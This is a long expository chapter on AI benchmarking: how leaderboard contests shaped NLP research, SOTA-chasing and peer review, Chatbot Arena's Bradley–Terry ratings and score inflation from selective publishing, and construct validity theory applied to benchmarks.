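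The counts are convincing evidence that research narrowed, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused it. In Koch and Peterson's own history, benchmarks already dominated in the 1990s and 2000s, yet decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at some point in those years. Koch and Peterson reply that theory and peer review still had some influence then, and that computers were too slow for any one method to outperform the others by much. If so, faster chips, larger data sets and funding from a few companies may explain the change after 2012 better than benchmark scoring does. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint on the same history, describes deep networks and benchmark scoring as reinforcing each other, because deep networks did best on accuracy and, since nobody could see how they worked, there was little else to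 judge them by.

Diversity of methods may matter most in a field that relies on contests, because a contest can only compare methods that somebody is still working on, and it gives nobody a reason to continue with a losing one. When support vector machines were winning, a researcher who followed the scores would have given up on neural networks. AlexNet could win in 2012 because a small group had kept working on neural networks for more than two decades, even though they were unfashionable.

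Outsiders also find it harder to enter now than in 1987, when a researcher with an unfashionable method needed only an invitation. By Koch and Peterson's figures, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, over three times what the US government spent. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), who argues in *Position* for putting ideas ahead of scores, complains that reviewers may reject a good idea because its author can't afford large experiments.

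Koch and Peterson think we can't know whether a monoculture has built knowledge better or worse than freer research would have. We can't observe how the field would have developed without benchmarks.

### What happened after 2015

SQuAD alone shows that Manning was wrong to suspect that dramatic gains might stay confined to sound and images. He had dreamed of halving an error rate, and in four years the best systems on SQuAD cut the first baseline's error by about nine tenths. Most of that gain also appeared on questions that were new to the systems.

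He also expected the designers to be people who know about language. Koch and Peterson trace the later advances mainly to two ideas from Google. One was to train networks by having them predict words in huge amounts of ordinary text, without labels from annotators. The other was the transformer, a network design from 2017 that can relate any word in a passage to any other. Neither idea required a theory of nouns and verbs. François Chollet, a prominent deep-learning engineer, told Koch and Peterson that he and his colleagues build systems, test them on benchmarks and "don't really have theory".

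His prediction that the problems of the domain would remain has held up better. Miller and colleagues tried to find out why systems did so much worse on Reddit posts and product reviews than on newspaper articles. They compared the kinds of answer, the grammatical distance between question and passage, and the reasoning each question required, but these explained little or none of the drop. Leaderboard scores can show that one variety of English is harder than another, but why it is harder is a question about language that researchers can't answer from the scores. Higher tagging scores also haven't settled whether "collecting" in Austen's sentence is a noun or a verb.

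By 2026 the most impressive results no longer came from benchmarks. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out the full result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people had ever written in the language.

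The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the proven theorem exactly matches the one in Mathlib, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

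None of the faults in a test set can explain such a result. The model could not have memorised a proof that nobody had found. It had no annotators' habits to copy, and it could not rely on a shortcut like "assume entailment if the words overlap", because the checker rejects any invalid step. Chance does not undermine the result either, since one correct proof is enough however many attempts failed. The result therefore refutes the view that systems developed through leaderboard competition only ever learn to exploit leaderboards.

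A proof is evidence that an ability exists, but it is little evidence of how often that ability will appear. Measuring that still requires a benchmark, with a sample of problems and a count of successes. Neither proof shows a historian whether a model can label letters from 1750 correctly. The Riemann proof was also joint work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

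Hardt reasons that if progress in AI is real, then benchmarks must in some sense have worked, though he admits that this is hindsight. The contests of 1987, 1988 and 2012 pushed research towards methods that led to today's models. But chips, data and money also mattered, and nobody has a way to measure how much of the progress came from benchmarks.

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) go further than Manning did. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, they argue that the tables of scores in their field are irrelevant to knowledge and bad for the environment and for equality. The charge of irrelevance is too strong if it covers every table, because SQuAD's table predicted fairly well which systems would do better on Reddit posts that none of their makers had tried. A narrower complaint still stands, because a lead of a point or two may vanish on the next kind of text, a score on one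 kind of text doesn't carry over to another, and a system can set a record without anybody learning why.

The last of these now applies to mathematics too. Alpöge tried to produce a version of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have an explanation they can follow.

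## Why do researchers and companies keep competing on scores?

Few researchers defend papers that set a record but teach nothing, yet many still write them. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, call this SOTA-chasing, which they define as reporting state-of-the-art scores while contributing little of lasting value. AlexNet also set a record, but it doesn't count as SOTA-chasing because it changed what experts believed. Since nobody could favour SOTA-chasing under this definition, Church and Kordoni spend little time arguing against it and mostly ask how it harms the field and what causes it.

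### What competition crowds out

Their first complaint is that a race for first place distracts people from more useful comparisons. The counterexample is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared tests for search engines. Participants sign a form agreeing not to advertise their results. One TREC overview paper grouped the entries by type of method so that readers could compare the types. Neural language models such as BERT did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods.

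Church and Kordoni contrast this with MRQA, a 2019 competition meant to test, among other things, whether question-answering systems can cope with unfamiliar material. The organisers used six collections of questions for training, six for development and six for the final test. Their results page opened with a leaderboard and included congratulations to the winners. Church and Kordoni would have liked them to divide the collections in several ways. That might have shown, for instance, whether a system trained on questions from crowd workers can handle questions that people typed into a search engine.

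TREC's conclusion about language models also came from comparing scores, and anyone could group the entries on an ordinary leaderboard in the same way. TREC differs in what its organisers chose to report. Its ban on advertising helps because it applies to everyone, whereas a single team that kept quiet while its rivals boasted would only lose publicity. Church and Kordoni admit that even at TREC, people find it hard to resist boasting.

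The second harm is that people from other disciplines leave. In 2014, Church and Kordoni attended an ACL workshop in memory of Charles Fillmore, the linguist behind FrameNet, a database of word meanings. They found his colleagues worried that their work no longer mattered to the ACL. Reviewers sometimes tell authors that resources like FrameNet are irrelevant now that BERT works so well. This is the impression of two long-standing members, but it fits the narrowing of methods that Koch and Peterson measured in conference papers.

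Their third worry was that claims of "superhuman" performance would raise expectations too high and lead to another collapse in funding. Church, who worked for the Chinese company Baidu and didn't speak Chinese, relied on its translation software in meetings. He found it amazingly good but far behind a human interpreter, although a test based on BLEU and speed might have favoured the machine. That was in early 2022. Systems have improved a great deal since, and funding hasn't collapsed.

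### Leaders and reviewers

Church and Kordoni suggest that one cause is a lack of leadership. They credit people like Charles Wayne at DARPA with choosing benchmarks to serve a long-term plan. Students now look for projects on websites that list the best scores and pick something likely to get into the next conference. Everyone's clicks count equally on these sites, and students far outnumber the established researchers who might take a longer view.

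This explanation has a weakness. Leaders can decide which scores people compete on, but they may want more competition. By one account, DARPA's yearly demand for metrics came from its director, Anthony Tether.

The other suggested cause is poor reviewing. For a 1999 conference, Church assigned each submission to a committee of specialists himself, spending about two minutes on each paper. In November 2021, ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles submissions to ACL's conferences, received about 3,000 papers, roughly ten times as many as the 1999 conference. Software chose most of the reviewers, and the editors had little time to correct its choices. When Church and Kordoni pointed out that one paper had gone to two close collaborators, the person in charge replied that there were too many such conflicts to fix.

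An author who can't count on a knowledgeable reviewer needs an argument that anyone can follow, and "our score is the highest" is ideal. Scores are also convenient for reviewers. The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* points out that an overloaded reviewer who finds one reason to rate a paper low can move on to the next task. The lack of a record score is an easy reason to find because the reviewer only has to look at a table.

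Church and Kordoni argue from experience and don't test whether authors chase scores more when reviewers know less about the topic. But interviews with other researchers do support a link between reviewing and chasing scores.

### What researchers say about it

Many of the researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues in 2022 and 2023 thought the field rewarded benchmark results above everything else. One said that a typical paper has to "get another 2%" and the bold entry in the table. These researchers believed a higher score was the only result that reviewers accepted without further justification.

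Most interviewees had little respect for work aimed at raising scores. A mid-career researcher was happy to leave "pushing numbers" to graduate students. But they also called it safe. When a new method such as BERT appears, researchers can apply it to one task after another with a good chance of success, and several interviewees had done this early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects. Asked for examples, one joked that you could sort their publications by citations and start at the top, which suggests that these papers are also well cited.

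*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had each co-written at least two recent ACL papers. Among those who took a side, 88 percent agreed that the field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks. Two thirds agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value.

These 327 people were about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, many respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The true figure could therefore be well below 88 percent. But many of the critics were experienced researchers, since 39 percent of the respondents had at least 21 publications in the field.

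Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many others would agree. The average guess about benchmarks was 65 percent, while the true figure was 88 percent, which suggests that researchers underestimate how widely colleagues share their view. If so, some may chase high scores because they wrongly think that everyone else admires them. But part of the gap comes from the way the survey recorded guesses. Respondents chose a range, such as 60 to 80 percent, and the researchers counted it as its midpoint. No guess could count as more than 90 percent, so overestimates could barely offset underestimates.

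Even 65 percent is a majority, so the typical respondent already expected most colleagues to agree. A simpler explanation is that people can dislike the competition and still have good reason to take part. A PhD student who thinks the field overvalues scores still needs to publish, and being the only one to stop competing would hurt the student without changing what reviewers expect.

If that is right, researchers should feel less pressure in fields where reviewers expect something else. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly PhD students, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. All three who worked in NLP said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. The two who studied how people use computers reported no such pressure, and one said that papers in that field can use older models.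 The two who worked on computer systems and privacy, where reviewers look for things like formal proofs, also reported no such pressure. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but their answers are consistent with reviewers being a large part of the cause.

Sadeghi and colleagues emphasize a paradox. They report that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide when choosing a model. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and only three described using a leaderboard to narrow down the options. The paradox may be real for people who follow leaderboards closely, but the study included few of them.

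### What a ranking leaves out of the price

A company choosing a model has to consider more than its accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a customer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a customer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compare its preferences with those of people who use models.

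Suppose a company wants to sort a million reviews a month. Model A is 92 percent accurate and costs $5,000 a month to run, while model B is 90 percent accurate and costs $500. If each correct label is worth v dollars to the company, then

net benefit = 1,000,000 × accuracy × v − running cost

| Value of a correct label | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $4,200 | $8,500 |
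| $1 | $915,000 | $899,500 |

A gives the company 20,000 more correct labels for an extra $4,500, so it is the better choice only if each extra correct label is worth more than 22.5 cents. An accuracy leaderboard ranks A first regardless of what a correct label is worth.

Another difference is that users benefit from any gain in accuracy, while a model's makers get credit on the leaderboard only for a gain that changes its rank. In an example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a simple word-counting model scores 78 percent on a task, an older neural network 81 and a large BERT-based model 92. Many users would be glad to have a small, fast model that scores 85, but it would not rank first.

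Users also care which errors a model makes. A model may fail on unfamiliar text or work worse for some groups of people than for others, but these problems affect its rank only if the test covers them.

No single ranking can suit everyone, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed and energy use. Visitors could then weight these figures to suit their needs and re-rank the models. They accept that developers build more efficient models even without such a requirement. DistilBERT, for example, is 40 percent smaller than BERT and 60 percent faster, and keeps 97 percent of BERT's performance. User demand evidently has some effect, but in 2026, seven of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed still wanted leaderboards to show what models cost.

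### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

All eight also preferred rankings based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the website that produces the best-known ranking of this kind. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of them or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

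The site can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that met weak opponents would have an unfair advantage. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each competitor a strength and derives every expected result from the strengths of the two sides. On the usual chess scale, if models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the probability that A wins is

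P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

Suppose A wins 64 of its 100 comparisons with B. That result corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. If B also wins 64 of 100 against C, then A should be about 200 points above C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Real votes are never this consistent, so a program searches for the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

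The method assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. This may happen because people ask the models different things.

The ratings are also purely relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which analyzes nearly 1.8 million of these votes, counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. So two equally rated models would keep their ratings even if every visitor disliked both answers.

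Chiang and colleagues also calculate error bars. They rank one model below another only if its entire error bar lies below the other's, so several models can share a rank. This keeps readers from taking small differences seriously, if each published score comes from a fair sample of votes.

### Publishing only the best score

A high place in the Arena is valuable publicity for a company because journalists and the industry follow the ranking closely. The lead can change quickly. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as implausible unless companies were testing several versions at once, since a week is too short to develop a new model.

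"The Leaderboard Illusion" examined about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that companies could enter unnamed versions of a model, see the scores privately, and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March of that year. The paper discloses that most of the research team worked for Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

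As with the best of many training runs, luck inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions with the same true rating, 1,200, and chance adds an error to each measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating will be about 1,215. The extra 15 points are pure luck. The effect grows with the number of versions, but ever more slowly:

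| Versions tested | Average inflation with 10 points of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Noise can realistically shift a model's rating by ten points. If a model faces evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n, or 10 points after 1,200 votes. A 15-point advantage raises a model's chance of winning a comparison only from 50 to 52 percent, but it can move the model up several places because many models have similar ratings.

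Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error bars of the two identical models overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company allowed to choose the higher of the two scores will gain from that noise.

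The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's figures are inconsistent. It says in one place that testing 10 versions gained about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 gained about 50. LMArena replied that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, and ties would lower that, so LMArena's estimate is plausible for the part of the gain due to luck.

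LMArena added that a company may find a version that really is better, which a good test should help it do. Suppose the ten versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the noise. The best measured score will then be about 22 points above the true average, and on average half of that gap is real. Both sides are therefore partly right. The company has found a better version than a random choice would have given it, but the published score still overstates that version's rating by about 11 points on average. A rival that could test only one version gets neither the better version nor the inflated score.

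The part of a score that comes from luck should disappear if the site measures the chosen version again using only new votes. If the site combines old and new votes instead, a rating that is 15 points too high after 2,000 votes should still be about 7.5 points too high after another 2,000. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

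The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* go further in one respect by making any score from anonymous pre-release testing preliminary until the site has collected "enough" new votes, however many versions the company tested. The operators now also keep a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had quietly stopped appearing while only 47 were officially listed as retired. But companies can still test several versions without making all the scores public. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of about three versions at a time.

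New votes can't correct the score of a model that its makers have tuned to the preferences of the Arena's voters. Sadeghi and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for chat, which differed substantially from the model Meta released. Under the 2026 rules, the operators remove a model if the public version differs from the one they tested before release.

Competing also gives companies data they can use for training, because a company that runs its own model sees every request the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They also trained a model on data mixtures containing either no Arena data or 70 percent. With the Arena data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while performance on other tasks improved little.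 LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result is still evidence that training on Arena requests can improve a score on similar requests without making the model better in general.

### Asking reviewers to want something else

Arena's operators can change their rules in a day, but ACL has to persuade thousands of reviewers. The *Reviewing Advice* for ACL's 2021 conference told reviewers not to accept a paper just because its results were better, or reject one just because they did not beat the state of the art. It acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that did not set a record.

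ACL Rolling Review's guidelines now list 17 reviewer heuristics, which are quick reasons for marking a paper down. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) shows that "The results do not surpass the latest SOTA" was still on the list in May 2026. The list also still included the demand that authors compare their work with a "closed" model, one whose inner workings its owner keeps private. Similarly, one researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues in an interview that reviewers had asked why the work didn't use a larger model, which an academic budget could not cover.

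REVAS is a program that comments on draft reviews. A reviewer can paste in the list of a paper's weaknesses, see which comments the program flags, and decide whether to change them. In a trial in March 2026, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews improved after reviewers edited them, but the improvement was measured with REVAS itself, so it may only mean that reviewers learned to write comments the program doesn't flag. The March version also checked only general qualities, such as whether a comment was specific. The check for complaints that a paper doesn't set a record score was added in May, so the trial can't show whether reviewers now make fewer of them. ACL Rolling Review planned a better test, checking whether authors complain less about their reviews.

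The interviews suggest that written advice hasn't stopped reviewers from expecting comparisons with the best scores, though it may have made such demands less common. Researchers described this expectation to Gururaja and colleagues more than a year after the 2021 conference, and to Sadeghi and colleagues later still.

Reviewers who stop looking for a record score need something else to judge. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that authors state an idea about how a system works, predict what pattern should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. One training method, for instance, blends pairs of examples, such as two pictures, along with their labels. If the method works as intended, the model's output should change roughly in proportion as one picture shifts into the other. A reviewer could check whether this happened in a small model that would never top a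 leaderboard. This check takes longer than finding the best score in a table, and the reviewer has to understand the idea.

Reviewers lack time. ACL Rolling Review (2026) reports that it received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, nearly six times as many as in November 2021, and that 38 percent came from authors with no available publication record. ACL approved new rules to make the workload sustainable, starting with papers submitted in October 2026. If Church and Kordoni are right that hurried, poorly matched reviewers are a main cause of SOTA-chasing, those rules may reduce it more than any advice about record scores.

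## What does it take to show that a test measures what it claims?

Diaz-Rodriguez advises predicting a pattern and then looking for it. Psychologists have checked their tests in a similar way since the 1950s, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Researchers use the term "construct" for a quality they can only infer from what they observe, and "reasoning" and "hate speech" are constructs too. Construct validity is the extent to which scores support claims about a construct.

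The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the committee, explained how such an investigation works in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

### A test of anxiety

Suppose students' scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a researcher claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague could suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students care more about exams. They can test this by threatening students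 with a loss of money. If the questionnaire measures ambition, its scores should predict sweating less well under this threat than after the exam news.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to friends, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest. The scores have almost no correlation with career aims or social class, which counts against ambition as the explanation. No single result proves the claim, but it is hard to think of another construct that would produce all of them.

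Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. If a prediction from this network fails, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A researcher who changes the theory in response has to check the new version on new data, because otherwise no result could count against the test.

They also recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. If students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low mark isn't good evidence of weak mathematics. If coaching raises students' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of what they learn at school. Singh and colleagues similarly found that training on Arena requests doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

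In 1955, construct validity was one of four official types of validity, and researchers often acted as if any one type were enough. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that construct validity is the only type and that the others are kinds of evidence for it. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, added that validity is a matter of degree and can rise or fall with new findings. He arranged the evidence in a table that separated the interpretation of scores from their use. Shepard (2016) considers that table a mistake because it separated things that belong together, and wants researchers to check validity for each use of a test.

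So nobody can certify a benchmark as valid once and for all. Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### From a concept to a score

Researchers have to define the construct before they can collect such evidence. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the path from an idea to a number into four levels. Their main example is democracy, which political scientists score country by country.

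| Level | What it contains | For democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Fair elections, civil rights, majority rule, social equality |
| Systematised concept | The definition one researcher adopts | For example, government by leaders chosen in free elections with universal suffrage |
| Indicator | The procedure for giving scores | For example, a scale from 0 to 10 with rules for awarding points |
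| Score | The result for one case | For example, 5 out of 10 for Mexico before 2000 |

The step from a definition to an indicator is called operationalisation, and people also use that word for the indicator itself.

Someone who thinks 5 is the wrong score for Mexico might accept the definition of democracy but think the scale applies it badly, which is a problem of measurement. Or they might think the definition should include social equality, a disagreement that data about Mexico can't settle. Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep these arguments apart and to judge an indicator only against the definition it is supposed to apply.

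An indicator can leave out part of the definition. Pamela Paxton noticed that several leading scholars defined democracy by universal suffrage but used indicators that covered only whether men could vote. When she included women, the scores changed substantially. An indicator can also include something irrelevant. Tatu Vanhanen measured political competition partly by the share of votes that didn't go to the largest party. A country whose largest party wins 55 percent scores 45 on this measure, and one whose largest party wins 30 percent scores 70. But the second country may just have more parties, and critics objected that this is a fact about its party system.

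Scores can also lead researchers to improve a definition. Some countries in Central and South America scored well on measures of democracy because they held fairly free elections, although their armies still controlled much of what the government did. Many scholars responded by adding to their definition a requirement that the elected government have real power to govern.

People who argue about whether language models can reason often skip the second level. If one person takes reasoning to mean reaching right answers to hard problems and another takes it to mean reaching them by valid steps, the same benchmark result may convince only the first, and both could be right by their own definitions. Benchmark makers can avoid some of this disagreement by stating their definition, and a team that reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks checked whether they had.

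### Measurement in computing

Most computer scientists, unlike social scientists, aren't used to separating a construct from its operationalisation. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that failing to separate the two has harmed people. Computer scientists mainly check a program by testing how well it predicts unseen data, and a program can pass that check while predicting the wrong thing.

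For example, some American health systems use programs to find the patients who most need extra care. Need is hard to measure, so many of these programs predict the future cost of each patient's care instead. But costs depend on access to doctors as well as on health. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, and that only 18 percent of the patients one program selected were Black. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this problem.

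Jacobs and Wallach also describe a failure of reliability. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated people's monthly income by adding up their wages over a one-month period that began when they made their claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

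Other people had already exposed both failures. Jacobs and Wallach therefore show that measurement theory explains known mistakes well, but they give weaker evidence that it would have prevented them. But the check on Universal Credit would have taken little work, and it needed no theory beyond the idea that a person's income shouldn't depend on when the counting starts.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge other models' answers. A judge that gives an answer the same mark every time is reliable, but if it favours long answers, its marks are a poor measure of quality. In the same year, Alaa and colleagues called on the makers of medical language-model benchmarks to put construct validity first, and Salaudeen and colleagues made a similar case for language-model benchmarks in general.

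### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that researchers had attached to "validity". Five of these kinds of validity, plus ecological validity, cover most of what someone would want to know about a benchmark. In this table, the benchmark is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning.

| Validity | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Mathematicians find the items sensible and the ranking of models unsurprising |
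| Content | Do the items cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Experts compare the items with a written definition |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the construct? | Models that do well also do well on other mathematics tests |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs? | The scores correlate less with history quizzes than with mathematics tests |
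| Predictive | Do the scores predict related results outside the test? | Models with high scores make fewer mistakes in engineering calculations |
| Ecological | Does the test resemble the situations that matter? | The items look like problems people actually bring to a model |

Face validity depends on impressions, so it can't establish much, but an implausible score is a useful warning. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A program that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

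Like the measures of democracy, a test can lack content validity because it leaves out something relevant or includes something irrelevant. The natural language inference tests had the second fault, because a classifier could earn points from crowd workers' writing habits without seeing the premise. Experts who read the items one at a time may miss this fault, since each item looks fine on its own.

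Convergent evidence is only as good as the measures used for comparison. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant in an American court will commit another crime, counts new arrests as new crimes. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that also count arrests. But all of them would share the same error, because police sometimes arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones. Perfect agreement isn't ideal either, because the new test would add nothing to the old one.

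Discriminant evidence is evidence that two measures capture different things, so a low correlation between them is the desired result. Kenneth Bollen argued that voter turnout measures political participation rather than democracy, and supported this by showing that turnout correlates only weakly with other proposed measures of democracy.

Predictive validity, as Jacobs and Wallach use the term, requires measurements to predict other things related to what they are meant to measure. For example, if the opinions a system finds in film reviews also predict ticket sales, that is evidence that it has measured what audiences think. Correctly labeling another 1,000 reviews is good evidence that the system can label film reviews, but it isn't enough to show predictive validity.

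Researchers can also check whether a measure supports a theory they already have good reason to believe. Zachary Elkins did this with the theory that democracies rarely fight one another. A graded measure of democracy supported the theory, but a measure that only divided countries into democracies and non-democracies gave no significant support. Elkins took this as evidence for the graded measure. His argument assumes the theory is true, so the same result can't also be used as evidence for the theory. His results also show that measures can correlate strongly, as these two kinds do, and still lead to different conclusions.

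Ecological validity is the easiest kind of validity to overrate, because an artificial test can still predict something useful. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care whether anyone can handle blocks, as long as the scores predict how well people will do the job. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models' abilities using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, and concedes that the tasks are contrived. In one of them, the model reads drawing code and names the shape it would produce.

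### What agreement between annotators shows

Researchers can check some measurements against facts. If a survey asks people whether they voted, for example, official records show whether they did. No such record exists for whether a post is hateful or whether "collecting" is a noun in a sentence by Jane Austen, so researchers usually treat annotators' decisions as the gold standard. The usual evidence for its quality is that the annotators agreed with one another.

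This agreement is a form of reliability, and labels can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a project defines hate speech as an attack on people because of the group they belong to. To keep the work simple, the project tells annotators to label as hate speech every post that contains a word from a list of slurs. The annotators agree almost perfectly. Of 1,000 posts, 100 contain a slur, but in 40 of those the writer is only reporting abuse that somebody else shouted. Another 50 posts attack a group without using any word on the list.

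A program that searches for the listed words will score close to 100 percent against this gold standard. Measured against the project's own definition, its precision is 60 percent (60/100) and its recall is 55 percent (60/110). More annotators would not help, because they would all follow the same rule.

Annotators' judgements are measurements, and they may be faulty. Cronbach and Meehl describe psychologists who check whether a drawing test reveals rigid personalities by comparing its results with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has called one easy-going patient "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a crooked blotter on the desk. There is no obvious reason to trust that rating more than the drawing test. If the two agree, they probably have something in common, but finding out what requires further evidence.

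A measure can also become better than the judgements it started from. People first judged heat by touch, and a thermometer that completely disagreed with them would have been useless. But thermometers gave more consistent results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why they worked. People now trust a thermometer over touch. A language model might likewise come to label texts better than the annotators who made its gold standard, but its agreement with them couldn't show this, because its score would fall whenever it was right and they were wrong.

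### What the correlations should be

Convergent and discriminant evidence both consist of correlations, so it helps to know what size to expect. The simplest tool for this is the latent factor model, which treats a test score as part construct and part everything else:

x = λθ + ε

Here x is a system's score on the test and θ (theta) is its level of the construct, both standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across systems. The loading λ (lambda) is the correlation between the score and the construct. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, such as confusing instructions or luck, and is assumed to be unrelated to the construct and to the errors on other tests. Since the variance of x is 1, a test with a loading of 0.9 gets 0.9², or 81 percent, of its variance from the construct and the other 19 percent from the error.

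Suppose a second test of the same construct has a loading of 0.8. The errors are unrelated, so the construct is the only thing the two scores share, and their expected correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the tests measure different constructs, the product has to be multiplied by the correlation between those constructs, written φ (phi):

correlation of the scores = λ₁ × λ₂ × φ

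| What the two tests measure | φ | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same construct | 1 | 0.72 |
| Two loosely related constructs | 0.3 | 0.22 |
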